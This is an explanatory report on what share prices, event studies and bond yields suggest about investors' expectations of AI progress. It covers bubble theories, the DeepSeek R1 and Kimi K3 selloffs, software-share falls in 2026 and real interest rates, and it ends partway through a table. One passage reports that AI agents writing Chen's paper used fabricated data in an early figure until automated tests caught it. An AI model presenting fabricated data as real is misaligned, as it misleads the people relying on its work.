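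Gutierrez and Ready reran the model with the original code and found that the fall in prices depends on a simplifying assumption. In the simpler version, people decide whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the discount rate jumps. When people can adopt at any time, good news brings the expected adoption date forward gradually, and prices rise throughout. Extreme settings can still produce a fall, but Gutierrez and Ready consider them implausible.

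They also looked for prices that fell while profits were still improving, which is the theory's most distinctive prediction. In the internet crash, profitability fell along with prices. For companies held by five large AI funds, share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Nvidia's shares fell in November 2026 after it reported that revenue had doubled, but the inquiry into its accounts is a simpler explanation than the theory for the worst of the fall. The Nasdaq also recovered within a week, whereas the extra risk from economy-wide adoption should last.

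### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a model in which people hold the shares as insurance against AI taking their income. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated most of the paper, including its model and calculations. Chen wrote the preface, supplied an outline and automated tests, and corrected a few errors by hand.

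Each year in the model there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share halves because the owners of private AI companies take more. The household then consumes 75% as much as before (0.5 × 1.5), and an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it. Dividends from listed AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by only a fifth. The household is therefore willing to pay extra for AI shares, because they pay best when it most needs money.

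The table shows how many dollars investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A yearly chance of 1% doubles the price of AI shares relative to other shares with the same dividends. A risk of extinction lowers the price, because nobody would be left to collect on the insurance. By this logic, AI shares would fall if a government credibly promised to compensate people who lost income to AI, because those people would need less insurance. AI shares might also fall if investors concluded from a new model that AI was both more capable and more dangerous.

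The evidence for the theory is thin. The main evidence is that the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since 2015, but faster earnings growth could explain that equally well. The model also assumes that households can't buy shares in the most important private AI companies, which became less true when Anthropic listed. Chen is frank about the paper's other faults. The agents overlooked relevant research, and the opening figure in early drafts used fabricated data until the tests caught it. One of the three propositions, about when households would try to block AI development, is wrong as written, though the figures in the table don't depend on it.

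### Disagreement and betting against shares

Other theories explain how prices can rise above any reasonable estimate of future profits. Many start from the fact that it is easier to bet on a share than against it. To bet against a share, known as short selling, an investor borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. An investor who does this at $100 with $50 in reserve loses the entire reserve if the price reaches $150. The lender may then force the investor to close the bet and take the loss, even if the price later falls to $40.

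If pessimists can't or won't sell short, optimists set the price. Suppose 100 investors can each afford one share of a company, and half think it is worth $140 while half think it is worth $60. If there are 40 shares, the 50 optimists compete for them and the price is $140, although the average valuation is $100. If the company sells another 20 shares, there are more shares than optimists, so the price has to fall to $60 to attract pessimists, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. In principle, a huge share sale like Anthropic's could depress prices in this way.

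Buyers may even pay more than they think a share is worth. Suppose two groups of investors both value a share at $100 today but will interpret next year's AI news differently. If businesses adopt AI agents quickly, the first group will value the share at $120 and the second at $80. If adoption is slow, it will be the other way round. Either way, one group will be willing to pay $120 next year, so both should be willing to pay nearly $120 now if they expect to be able to sell to that group. The economists Michael Harrison and David Kreps analysed this kind of speculation in 1978. If investors stopped disagreeing, the extra $20 would disappear, even if they all agreed that AI was advancing rapidly.

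A bubble can also persist when everyone knows about it. Wang and Chen describe models of "rational bubbles", in which the price is the sum of a fundamental value and a bubble. Investors will hold the bubble only if they expect it to grow fast enough to give them a fair return. Suppose they require 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that it will burst. The bubble then has to grow by 37.5% in each year it survives (1.1 / 0.8 = 1.375). The price can therefore accelerate and then collapse without any news about the technology.

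These models show what could happen, but it is harder to show that it did. Someone who already believes that AI shares are overpriced can explain almost any price by assuming enough disagreement. A better test would be whether shares that are costly or difficult to short are more overpriced than similar shares that are easy to short.

### Why prices might still be informative

One reason to take share prices seriously is that an investor who learned before others that AI progress was stalling could make a fortune by selling chip shares short. Funds therefore have good reason to test new models, track chip orders and hire people who understand the technology. One trader may know that customers are cancelling contracts, and another that a new training method works. Their trades combine this knowledge in a single price, even if the two traders never speak. *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize* (Cochrane,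 2013) describes efficient prices as the natural result of competition, relatively free entry and cheap information.

However, information about frontier AI is hard to get. The most relevant facts may concern unreleased models, and few traders could interpret them anyway. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all useful information, because if they did, nobody would pay to find out more, and prices would soon stop reflecting it.

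Traders who understand AI should gain influence as their bets succeed, but this can take a long time. If they start with 0.1% of the money in a market and triple it while everyone else breaks even, they still have only about 0.3%. Market prices also improve most on questions that come up repeatedly. Traders find out every quarter whether they were right about a company's revenue, but a transition to AI that can do every job would happen only once.

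Extreme outcomes are especially hard to bet on. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a post about the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), describes a hypothetical machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The post assumes that by then everyone will be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. The machine's last owner would get nothing of value, so nobody would buy it the day before, or on any earlier day. Its price today is therefore zero, even if every investor knows that transformative AI is coming. The post is mainly about interest rates, but the argument would also apply to shares that pay off only after such an event.

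The author concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, and a commenter explains why that matters. Investors who expected rapid progress had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, because its price rose as other people's expectations did. They could sell long before any transformation, and they may also expect property rights to survive it. But such a bet pays off only if other investors change their minds in time, so it is partly a forecast of opinion. Shares can therefore be underpriced for years even if some traders know better.

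The profits from those early bets may show that the market had underestimated AI, but a defender of efficient markets could say that the investors took a big risk and were lucky, or that the high return was fair compensation for the risk. Choosing between these explanations requires a model of how much return investors should get for bearing risk, and that model may be wrong. Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the efficient market hypothesis, calls this the joint hypothesis problem in his interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama*.

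Under the formula, whether a share is overpriced depends heavily on what return is assumed to be fair. Take a share that costs $50, with a $1 payout growing 5% a year. If 7% is a fair return, $50 is the right price. If 8% is fair, the share should cost $33.33, so it is 50% too expensive. Nobody knows the fair return on AI shares to within one percentage point. Fama concludes that most bubbles are visible only in hindsight. Econlib reports that he said in 2010 that people remember the warnings of high prices that came true and forget the others.

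This is a good reason to doubt people who confidently announce a bubble, but the same problem makes it hard to prove that prices are right. Prices are probably most trustworthy on questions where traders get frequent feedback, such as next year's chip sales, and least trustworthy on how capable AI will be in 2040.

### Trying to diagnose a bubble

Wang and Chen accept that no single test can get around the joint hypothesis problem and propose combining five kinds of evidence. An analyst would work out how much each company's business really depends on AI, estimate what the company is worth, and look for suspicious patterns in its price. The analyst would then measure hype and new share sales, and check whether infrastructure spending is likely to pay for itself.

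Wang and Chen measure overpricing as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated value. A share with a price of $150 and an estimated value of $100 scores about 0.41. A high score could mean the analyst has overlooked something valuable, so they look for a score that stays high and keeps rising while hype grows and revenue disappoints.

Tests of price patterns don't require an estimate of a company's value. The usual method estimates a coefficient for how strongly each price depends on the previous one. If the coefficient is 1, the price moves randomly from its current level. If it is above 1, departures from the starting price tend to grow. With a coefficient of 1.01 a day, a $10 departure grows to about $27 in 100 days. Other researchers fit a curve in which the price grows faster and faster and its swings come closer together as a possible crash approaches, but the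 results can change with the period they choose.

Standard tests for bubbles assume that prices are equally volatile at all times, so they can wrongly identify a turbulent period as a bubble. *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) uses a test that corrects for this. The test identified a bubble in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024. In the current boom, it found the strongest signs of a bubble at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at TSMC, a Taiwanese maker of advanced chips.

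But prices can also rise very fast because profits do. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, three months after the supposed bubble ended. The company's revenue then kept growing and doubled again in the year to November 2026. The test may have correctly detected unusual price movements in 2024, but it is hard to argue from Nvidia's later results that the shares were far too expensive.

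Wang and Chen sort AI companies into four categories. A "buildout" has heavy investment supported by plausible profits, and a "boom" has rapid, uncertain growth with improving finances. In a "bubble risk", prices are rising faster than the business is growing, and a "fragile bubble" also has worsening finances and depends on outside funding. In May 2026 they concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They were most worried about highly valued private developers, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They saw better support for the leading chipmakers, which had large revenues and high margins.

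That conclusion is plausible, but Wang and Chen based it on other people's figures and left the statistical work to a later study. The labels are also poor predictors of when prices will fall. Wang and Chen cite research finding that sharp rises in an industry's shares make a crash more likely but do not reliably lead to low returns on average. An overpriced share can also become reasonably priced without falling. If a share costs $150 but is worth $100, and its value grows 10% a year, its value will reach $150 in a little over four years. The price could stay flat meanwhile, even though the business grew by half.

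## How shares have reacted to new AI models

Economists can measure how a share moved when investors learned about a particular AI model without estimating the right price for the share, as they would have to do to judge whether it was too expensive. In the best-known cases, shares in chipmakers, software firms or rival AI developers fell sharply after a technical advance, so a sharp fall in such shares is not by itself a sign that progress has slowed.

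### How an event study works

An event study tests whether prices move unusually around the date of a news event. MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) describes the standard steps. The researcher first finds out when investors learned the news, then chooses a window of days to examine. The window often includes the day after an announcement, because companies may publish after the market closes. A longer window can capture the effects of leaks and slow reactions, but it also includes more unrelated news.

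Next, the researcher estimates how the share would have moved without the news. A common way is the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. A researcher might estimate both from the 120 trading days before the window. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share actually rises 5%, its abnormal return is 3.8 percentage points.

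The last step is to compare the movement with those on ordinary days. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, of 2 points, chance alone would produce a movement of at least 3.8 points, up or down, on about one day in 17. A single movement of that size therefore proves little. The average over 100 separate events would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

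That calculation works only if the events are separate. Kothari and Warner (2006) warn in *Econometrics of Event Studies* that when many companies share one event date, their returns tend to also move together for reasons unrelated to the event. Someone who counts eight software firms on the same afternoon as eight independent tests will be far too confident. Long windows are also a problem because noise of two points a day grows to about 10 points over 25 trading days and 32 over 250. An event study can therefore detect a model's effect on share prices over a week, but probably not over a year.

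Even a perfect event study measures only surprise, so progress already priced in produces no abnormal return. The method also removes any effect the news had on the whole market, which is a drawback when the technology could affect every company.

Most new models have no clear effect on share prices. Nvidia shares and the broad US index showed no systematic response to 30 model releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found share-price responses to 47 releases too noisy to support firm conclusions. Economists and journalists mostly write about the releases that moved prices, which makes investors seem to react more than they usually do.

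### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga (2026) compares two of these cases in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending $5.6 million on computing power to train the model that R1 was built on, not counting earlier experiments. A common estimate for GPT-4 is $79 million.

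Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability, but it was not especially cheap. Running the firm's full set of tests on K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as on Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
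| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The indices fell by almost the same amount both times. Chip suppliers lost the most in 2025, but in 2026 the biggest losers were Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that develop models much like Moonshot's.

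Taboga did not adjust these returns for the market. A rough adjustment assumes that Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100 and ignores α, which hardly matters over a day or two. In the first case, the index fell 3.0%, so Nvidia would be expected to fall 4.5%. It actually fell 17.0%, which leaves 12.5 percentage points unexplained. In the second case, the expected fall is 4.65%, almost exactly the 4.6% that Nvidia lost.

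The contrast also holds with figures lower or higher than 1.5. Nvidia's abnormal returns are −14.0 and −1.5 points if it normally moves as much as the index, and −11.0 and +1.6 points if it moves twice as much. Nvidia is also part of the index, so its fall in 2025 made the index fall further. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, the other companies fell about 1.8% on average, and the unexplained part of Nvidia's fall rises to about 14 points.

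Both falls followed technical advances, so neither was a sign that AI had stalled. Each model came close to the best in the world, and R1 did so at about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price.

Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs. If developers could build and run a leading model so cheaply, forecasts of chip sales looked too high. Kimi K3 came with no similar claim about low costs, and investors seem to have treated it as another model sold at existing prices. That was worst for companies that sold little besides similar models, such as Zhipu, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has online shops and a cloud business too.

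Electricity companies' shares support this explanation of the 2025 fall. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China's DeepSeek AI Advances* reports that on the morning of 27 January, US utilities were down 4.8% and the power producer Vistra was down more than 25%. Vistra doesn't compete with DeepSeek, so its shares most likely fell because investors expected data centres to need less electricity.

Companies that use AI did better than those that provide it. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, counted how often US companies mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Between 21 and 28 January 2025, companies that had mentioned it gained about 1.2% relative to those that had not, after adjustment for the market and two other common influences on returns. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Gains were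 larger among users that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which stood to benefit most from a cheap model they could run on their own computers.

President Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, which could have distorted these results. But Zhao repeated the test with words about tariffs instead of AI and found no effect. Zhao estimates that the 733 AI-using companies gained about $200 billion in total, compared with the roughly $600 billion that Nvidia alone lost on 27 January.

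### Other news, and what happened to chip demand

Taboga warns against treating either fall as the effect of a model. Companies were reporting quarterly results during both windows. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip shares more broadly, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have made the falls after Kimi K3 larger or smaller than the model alone would have caused.

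The size of the measured reaction also depends on the choice of dates. Prices did not fall much until a week after R1's release, and Taboga set the window using market commentary on when they moved. Choosing a window after seeing the prices makes it easier to find a large reaction. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure before R1's release, on 27 December 2024. If that figure frightened investors, they took a month to act on public information, which is hard to reconcile with the efficient market hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the cost became important only once R1 showed how good a model DeepSeek could build on that base model.

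Chip demand then rose instead of falling. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga also reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when DeepSeek released R1 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from the four leading US developers handled nearly 40 times as many tokens as before, although their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

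Taboga attributes the growth in chip demand partly to the Jevons paradox, in which use grows faster than efficiency. Cheaper AI was not the only cause, because new reasoning models and agents also used more tokens for each task. Nobody knows how many chips Nvidia would have sold without R1. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to shrink may have been right about the technology, but chip sales grew.

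Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.

### Software shares in early 2026

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its workplace agent, Claude Cowork, do legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX 14% and FactSet 10.5%. Software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion in market value over six trading days, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

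Nvidia fell 2.8% that Tuesday, while the Nasdaq fell 1.43%. If we again assume that Nvidia moves 1.5 times as much as the index, the market's fall explains all but about 0.7 points of Nvidia's. Investors apparently thought the new agent would take customers from software firms, but not that it would increase chip sales much.

The plug-ins were probably not the only cause. Thomson Reuters shares had already fallen about 22% in 2025, and the company's quarterly results were due two days later. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager at AGF Investments, told Reuters that investors sometimes react before looking into the facts.

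IBM's shares fell 13.2% on 23 February, their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic announced that its programming agent, Claude Code, could help modernize programs written in COBOL (Reuters, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, 2026). Banks, insurers and governments still run programs in this old language on IBM's mainframe computers, and updating them has long required large teams of consultants.

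AI's ability to modernize COBOL was less new than the fall suggests. Fortune (2026) points out that IBM already sold AI tools for this, and concludes that Wall Street "panicked". Anthropic had also held a webinar on using Claude Code to modernize old systems in August 2025, six months earlier. Investors may have learned on 23 February that Anthropic meant to compete for this work, but they did not learn of a sudden advance in AI's ability to do it.

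Better AI can reduce software firms' revenue even if customers keep using their products. Many firms charge for each person who uses a program. If a law firm pays $1,000 a year for each of 100 lawyers, and AI allows 70 lawyers to do the same work, the supplier's income from that firm drops by 30%. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment company Schroders, told Reuters that this threat to per-user pricing was one reason for the falls in software shares, and that the speed of AI advances made long-term valuations harder to defend.

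A small change in those long-term forecasts is enough to explain a large fall, even if investors don't believe that AI will destroy the company. The share in the valuation formula example pays $1 next year, with growth of 5% and a discount rate of 8%. Its price would fall by 18% if investors lowered their growth forecast from 5% to about 4.3%.

On 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to programs from companies such as FactSet, Intuit and Salesforce instead of bypassing them. Software shares jumped but did not recover their earlier losses. Investors had changed their minds about who would profit from Claude, even though it was no less capable than the day before.

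### An event study of AI agents

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) studied the COBOL episode more formally. The sample had eight companies, such as IBM and Accenture, that earn money from old computer systems, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. Gong compared them with seven other software and computing companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. The table shows average abnormal returns from the day before each event to the day after.

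| Event in 2026 | Service vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on Claude Code | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| 24 February: the day after IBM's fall | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | −0.04% | −3.06% |

The vendors' fall in February fits the idea that AI threatens their business. The financial companies' fall is harder to explain, since cheaper modernization should save them money. Gong suggests that investors in the March event were worried about the cost of reorganizing work around AI. Unrelated news about banks could also have caused the fall.

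The February result depends heavily on one day. If the window starts on 24 February instead of the 23rd, the vendors' abnormal return shrinks to −0.92% and the financial companies' becomes +0.26%. IBM's fall contributes about 1.7 percentage points to the vendors' average before the market adjustment. All 31 companies share the same event date, so the sample is much less informative than it sounds, for the reason Kothari and Warner give. Gong presents the study as exploratory.

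The abnormal returns may also understate the effect of the news. Investors were worried about AI's effect on software firms in general, so the seven comparison companies may have fallen for the same reason as the vendors. The returns are evidence of which companies investors thought AI would hurt more, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

### Shares that move with AI use

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) tracked AI use every week from January 2024 to April 2026, rather than looking at one announcement. Their records, from OpenRouter, covered 380 trillion tokens and more than 400 models. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a single number, the AI factor.

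They estimated how strongly each US share's price had moved with the AI factor over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for moves in the overall market. They then sorted the shares into five groups of about 680 and recorded each group's return the following week. The group most strongly linked to AI use beat the least linked group by an average of 0.604 percentage points a week, or about 37% compounded over a year, before trading costs.

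Part of this gap came from the boom in chip shares. When Borri and colleagues controlled for chipmakers' returns while estimating each company's link to AI use, the gap shrank to 0.35 points a week. The estimates for individual companies must also be rough, because each relies on only 13 weekly observations. Sorting hundreds of shares into groups averages out much of that error, but the whole test covers only two years, during which AI use grew very rapidly.

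The results around new models are the most relevant to technical progress. In five-day windows around releases by leading developers, the most AI-linked shares beat the least linked by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, with fairly weak evidence that it was more than chance. Releases by other developers had less effect. In weeks without a leading release, the gap was still 0.343 percentage points a week, more than half the overall average, so most of the overall gap did not depend on launches.

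Use of closed models, which include most frontier models, also mattered more than use of open-weight ones. Sorting shares by their link to closed-model use produced a gap of 0.516 points a week, compared with 0.230 for open-weight models. Investors seem to distinguish between kinds of AI use. But the AI factor measures adoption, so a price cut could raise it even if the best models hadn't improved. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers include unusually many developers.

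The higher returns may be fair compensation for risk, or good news about AI may have kept surprising investors. If they were surprised, they underestimated AI's commercial success, much as forecasters underestimated its test scores. The study can't fully separate these two explanations, and neither would show how fast the technology is improving.

### Whether AI risks affect returns

Investors might also care about the harm AI could do. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, measured daily news coverage of four AI risks: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. The measures are based on 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. A computer program grouped the articles by topic, and Shen matched the topics to an existing classification of AI risks.

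Shen then estimated how strongly each share responded to unexpected changes in each kind of news, and whether the more responsive shares earned higher returns. The link was reliable only for misinformation. After adjustment for other influences, the shares that responded most positively to it beat those that responded most negatively by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or about 6% to 7% a year.

The label "misinformation" is misleading because the measure's peaks mostly came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen argues that such news makes the rules clearer, which helps companies that invest heavily, and that investors demand a higher return from shares that do badly when the rules are unclear.

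This evidence is about regulation and risk, and it has almost no bearing on the pace of AI. The effect also appears in data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't depend on the rapid progress since then. None of the study's four measures covers failures of AI systems themselves, including the dangers of very capable AI, so the study could not test whether investors worry about them.

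### Which comparisons carry technical information

A fall in one group of shares could have many causes, but different kinds of news should produce different patterns of rises and falls across several groups. The table shows the patterns to expect if investors reasoned sensibly and nothing else affected prices that day.

| News | Chipmakers | Software firms that AI could replace | Companies that use AI |
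|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress has stalled | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| The same AI needs fewer chips | Fall, unless use grows enough | Fall | Rise |
| AI can do new kinds of work | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Interest rates have risen | Fall | Fall | Fall |

January 2025 fits the second row quite well, because chipmakers' shares fell while shares of companies that use AI rose. Early 2026 fits the third row only partly, because chipmakers' shares did not rise as the threat to software firms grew.

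The most useful way to judge the pace of AI progress from share prices is to compare chipmakers with the software firms that AI threatens. News of a stall should lower chipmakers' shares and raise those of the software firms, while higher interest rates or a general panic should hurt both. On 20 November 2026, for example, Nvidia and Intuit each fell by more than 12%. If investors had concluded that AI had stopped improving, one would expect Intuit to have risen. Each company also had bad news of its own that day, so even with this comparison, many events are needed to draw much of a conclusion.

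Comparing AI developers' share prices with each other is much less informative about the pace of AI progress. Zhipu's 35% fall suggests that investors expected it to lose customers to Moonshot, but they could have expected the same if Zhipu's next model had failed. A comparison between Nvidia and AMD shows which company's chips investors expect to sell better. A broad index such as the Nasdaq 100 mixes all these groups, which is why it fell by almost the same amount after two different pieces of news.

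Anthropic's listing in November 2026 allows a better test. If a new Claude model disappoints investors, Anthropic's shares should fall and those of a company like Thomson Reuters should rise. If a rival releases an equally good model at a tenth of the price, both should fall.

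## What bond yields say about expected AI progress

Government bonds avoid many of the problems with shares, because their payments don't depend on which companies profit from AI. The price of a US government bond, known as a Treasury, changes when investors revise how much they value future money, how much inflation they expect, or how much they trust the government to pay.

Suppose a Treasury bond pays $100 in 30 years and nothing before then. Someone who buys it for $40 earns a yield of about 3.1% a year. If the price rises to $45, a new buyer earns 2.7%, so yields fall when prices rise. Part of an ordinary bond's yield makes up for inflation. The payments on inflation-linked bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate.

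### Why AI might raise real interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push real interest rates up. They later turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which they were still revising in June 2026. Their main point is that people have less reason to save if they expect either a very good or a very bad outcome. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 gains little by saving today, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then gains nothing. When people save less and try to borrow more, interest rates rise.

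Hopes of rapid growth and fears of extinction can pull share prices in opposite directions, but both should raise real interest rates. The basic rule is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + preference parameter × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The preference parameter measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, the parameter is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common definition of an AI-driven economic explosion, would raise the rate to 31%. With growth still at 2%, an extinction risk of 5% a year would raise the rate to 8%.

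Actual rates were far lower. The 30-year US real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues thought investors were either right that transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years or badly wrong, in which case anyone who saw the mistake could profit by betting that rates would rise. They were most confident that investors were not expecting transformative AI within ten years.

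### How much a small chance of rapid growth should show

Few people are certain that AI will transform the economy, and this uncertainty greatly weakens the signal. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that the economy will grow 10% a year for 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%. Applying the rule to their average expected growth of 3.6% gives a real rate of 4.6%, which is too high. The bond's price depends on how much people will value its payment in each possible future, and they will value it much less if they are rich, so the high-growth future adds little to the price.

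With a preference parameter of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The calculation then has four steps:

1. At 10% growth, consumption after 30 years is 17.4 times today's (1.10³⁰), so an extra dollar is worth 1/17.4, or 0.057, of what it is worth now.
2. At 2% growth, consumption is 1.81 times today's (1.02³⁰), so an extra dollar is worth 0.552.
3. The average is 0.2 × 0.057 + 0.8 × 0.552 = 0.453. Thirty years of impatience at 1% divide this by 1.348 (1.01³⁰), so investors will pay about 34 cents today for a dollar in 30 years.
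4. Turning 34 cents into a dollar in 30 years takes a return of about 3.7% a year.

Without the chance of rapid growth, investors would pay 41 cents and earn 3.0%, so a one-in-five chance of the fastest sustained growth in history raises the yield by only 0.7 percentage points. Making people even richer in that future would hardly change the result, because the rich future contributes 0.011 of the 0.453 in the third step.

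The same method gives the other rates in this table.

| What investors expect | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 20% chance of extinction within the period, otherwise 2% growth | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 20% chance of 10% growth, 20% chance of a 1% yearly decline, otherwise 2% growth | 3.4% | 2.7% |

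Low real rates are much better evidence against a transformation within ten years than against one within 30. If investors saw a 20% chance of 30% growth over the coming decade, the 10-year rate should be clearly higher. But a 20% chance of transformation can't raise the 30-year rate by more than about 0.8 points, however fast the growth would be.

The last row shows that AI can also lower rates. Average growth in that row is 3%, higher than in the first row, but the 30-year rate is lower because people would badly need the bond's payment if AI made them poorer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that news that makes some futures worse can lower real rates in this way.

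Chow and colleagues discuss other cases in which expecting faster growth might not raise real interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that makes everyone richer gives nobody a reason to save less. New products could keep extra money valuable. A person with ten times today's income might have little use for more of today's goods but be eager to pay for a treatment that adds 20 healthy years. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". None of these exceptions applies to the risk of extinction, which should raise real rates in every model that Chow and colleagues consider.

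### Whether rates have followed growth in the past

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, the economy has tended to grow faster in the decade after real interest rates were high. This is weak evidence by itself, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow at the same time.

Chow and colleagues therefore also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was consistent, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. In their main comparison, between one survey and the next, they left out changes in expected growth above half a point so that outliers wouldn't distort the estimate. Applying it to AI means extrapolating from changes of half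 a point or less to a change of 28 points.

The 2023 paper was also meant to use news about patents to test whether higher expected growth raises interest rates, but that part was unfinished.

Because nobody can test how interest rates respond to extinction, the nearest evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors think about AI this way.

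### What yields did around new models

If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when they learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this, and its July 2026 version covers 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four developers most often near the top of a popular public ranking.

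Yields on both ordinary Treasuries and inflation-linked bonds fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks could explain this, as outsiders sometimes get early access to models. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

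Yields also move for many other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 random sets of 30 trading days, each with the same number of days in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around those days. If yields fell as much as they did around the real releases in only 50 of the 5,000 sets, chance would produce such a fall about 1% of the time. Doubling this to allow for equally unusual rises gives 2%.

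They also divided the releases using forecasts on the site Metaculus. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, so they counted these as news of faster progress; for the other 13, it moved later. The table shows how often movements at least as unusual as those observed would occur if releases had no effect, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond.

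| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted dates, 15 days either side | Shifted dates, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
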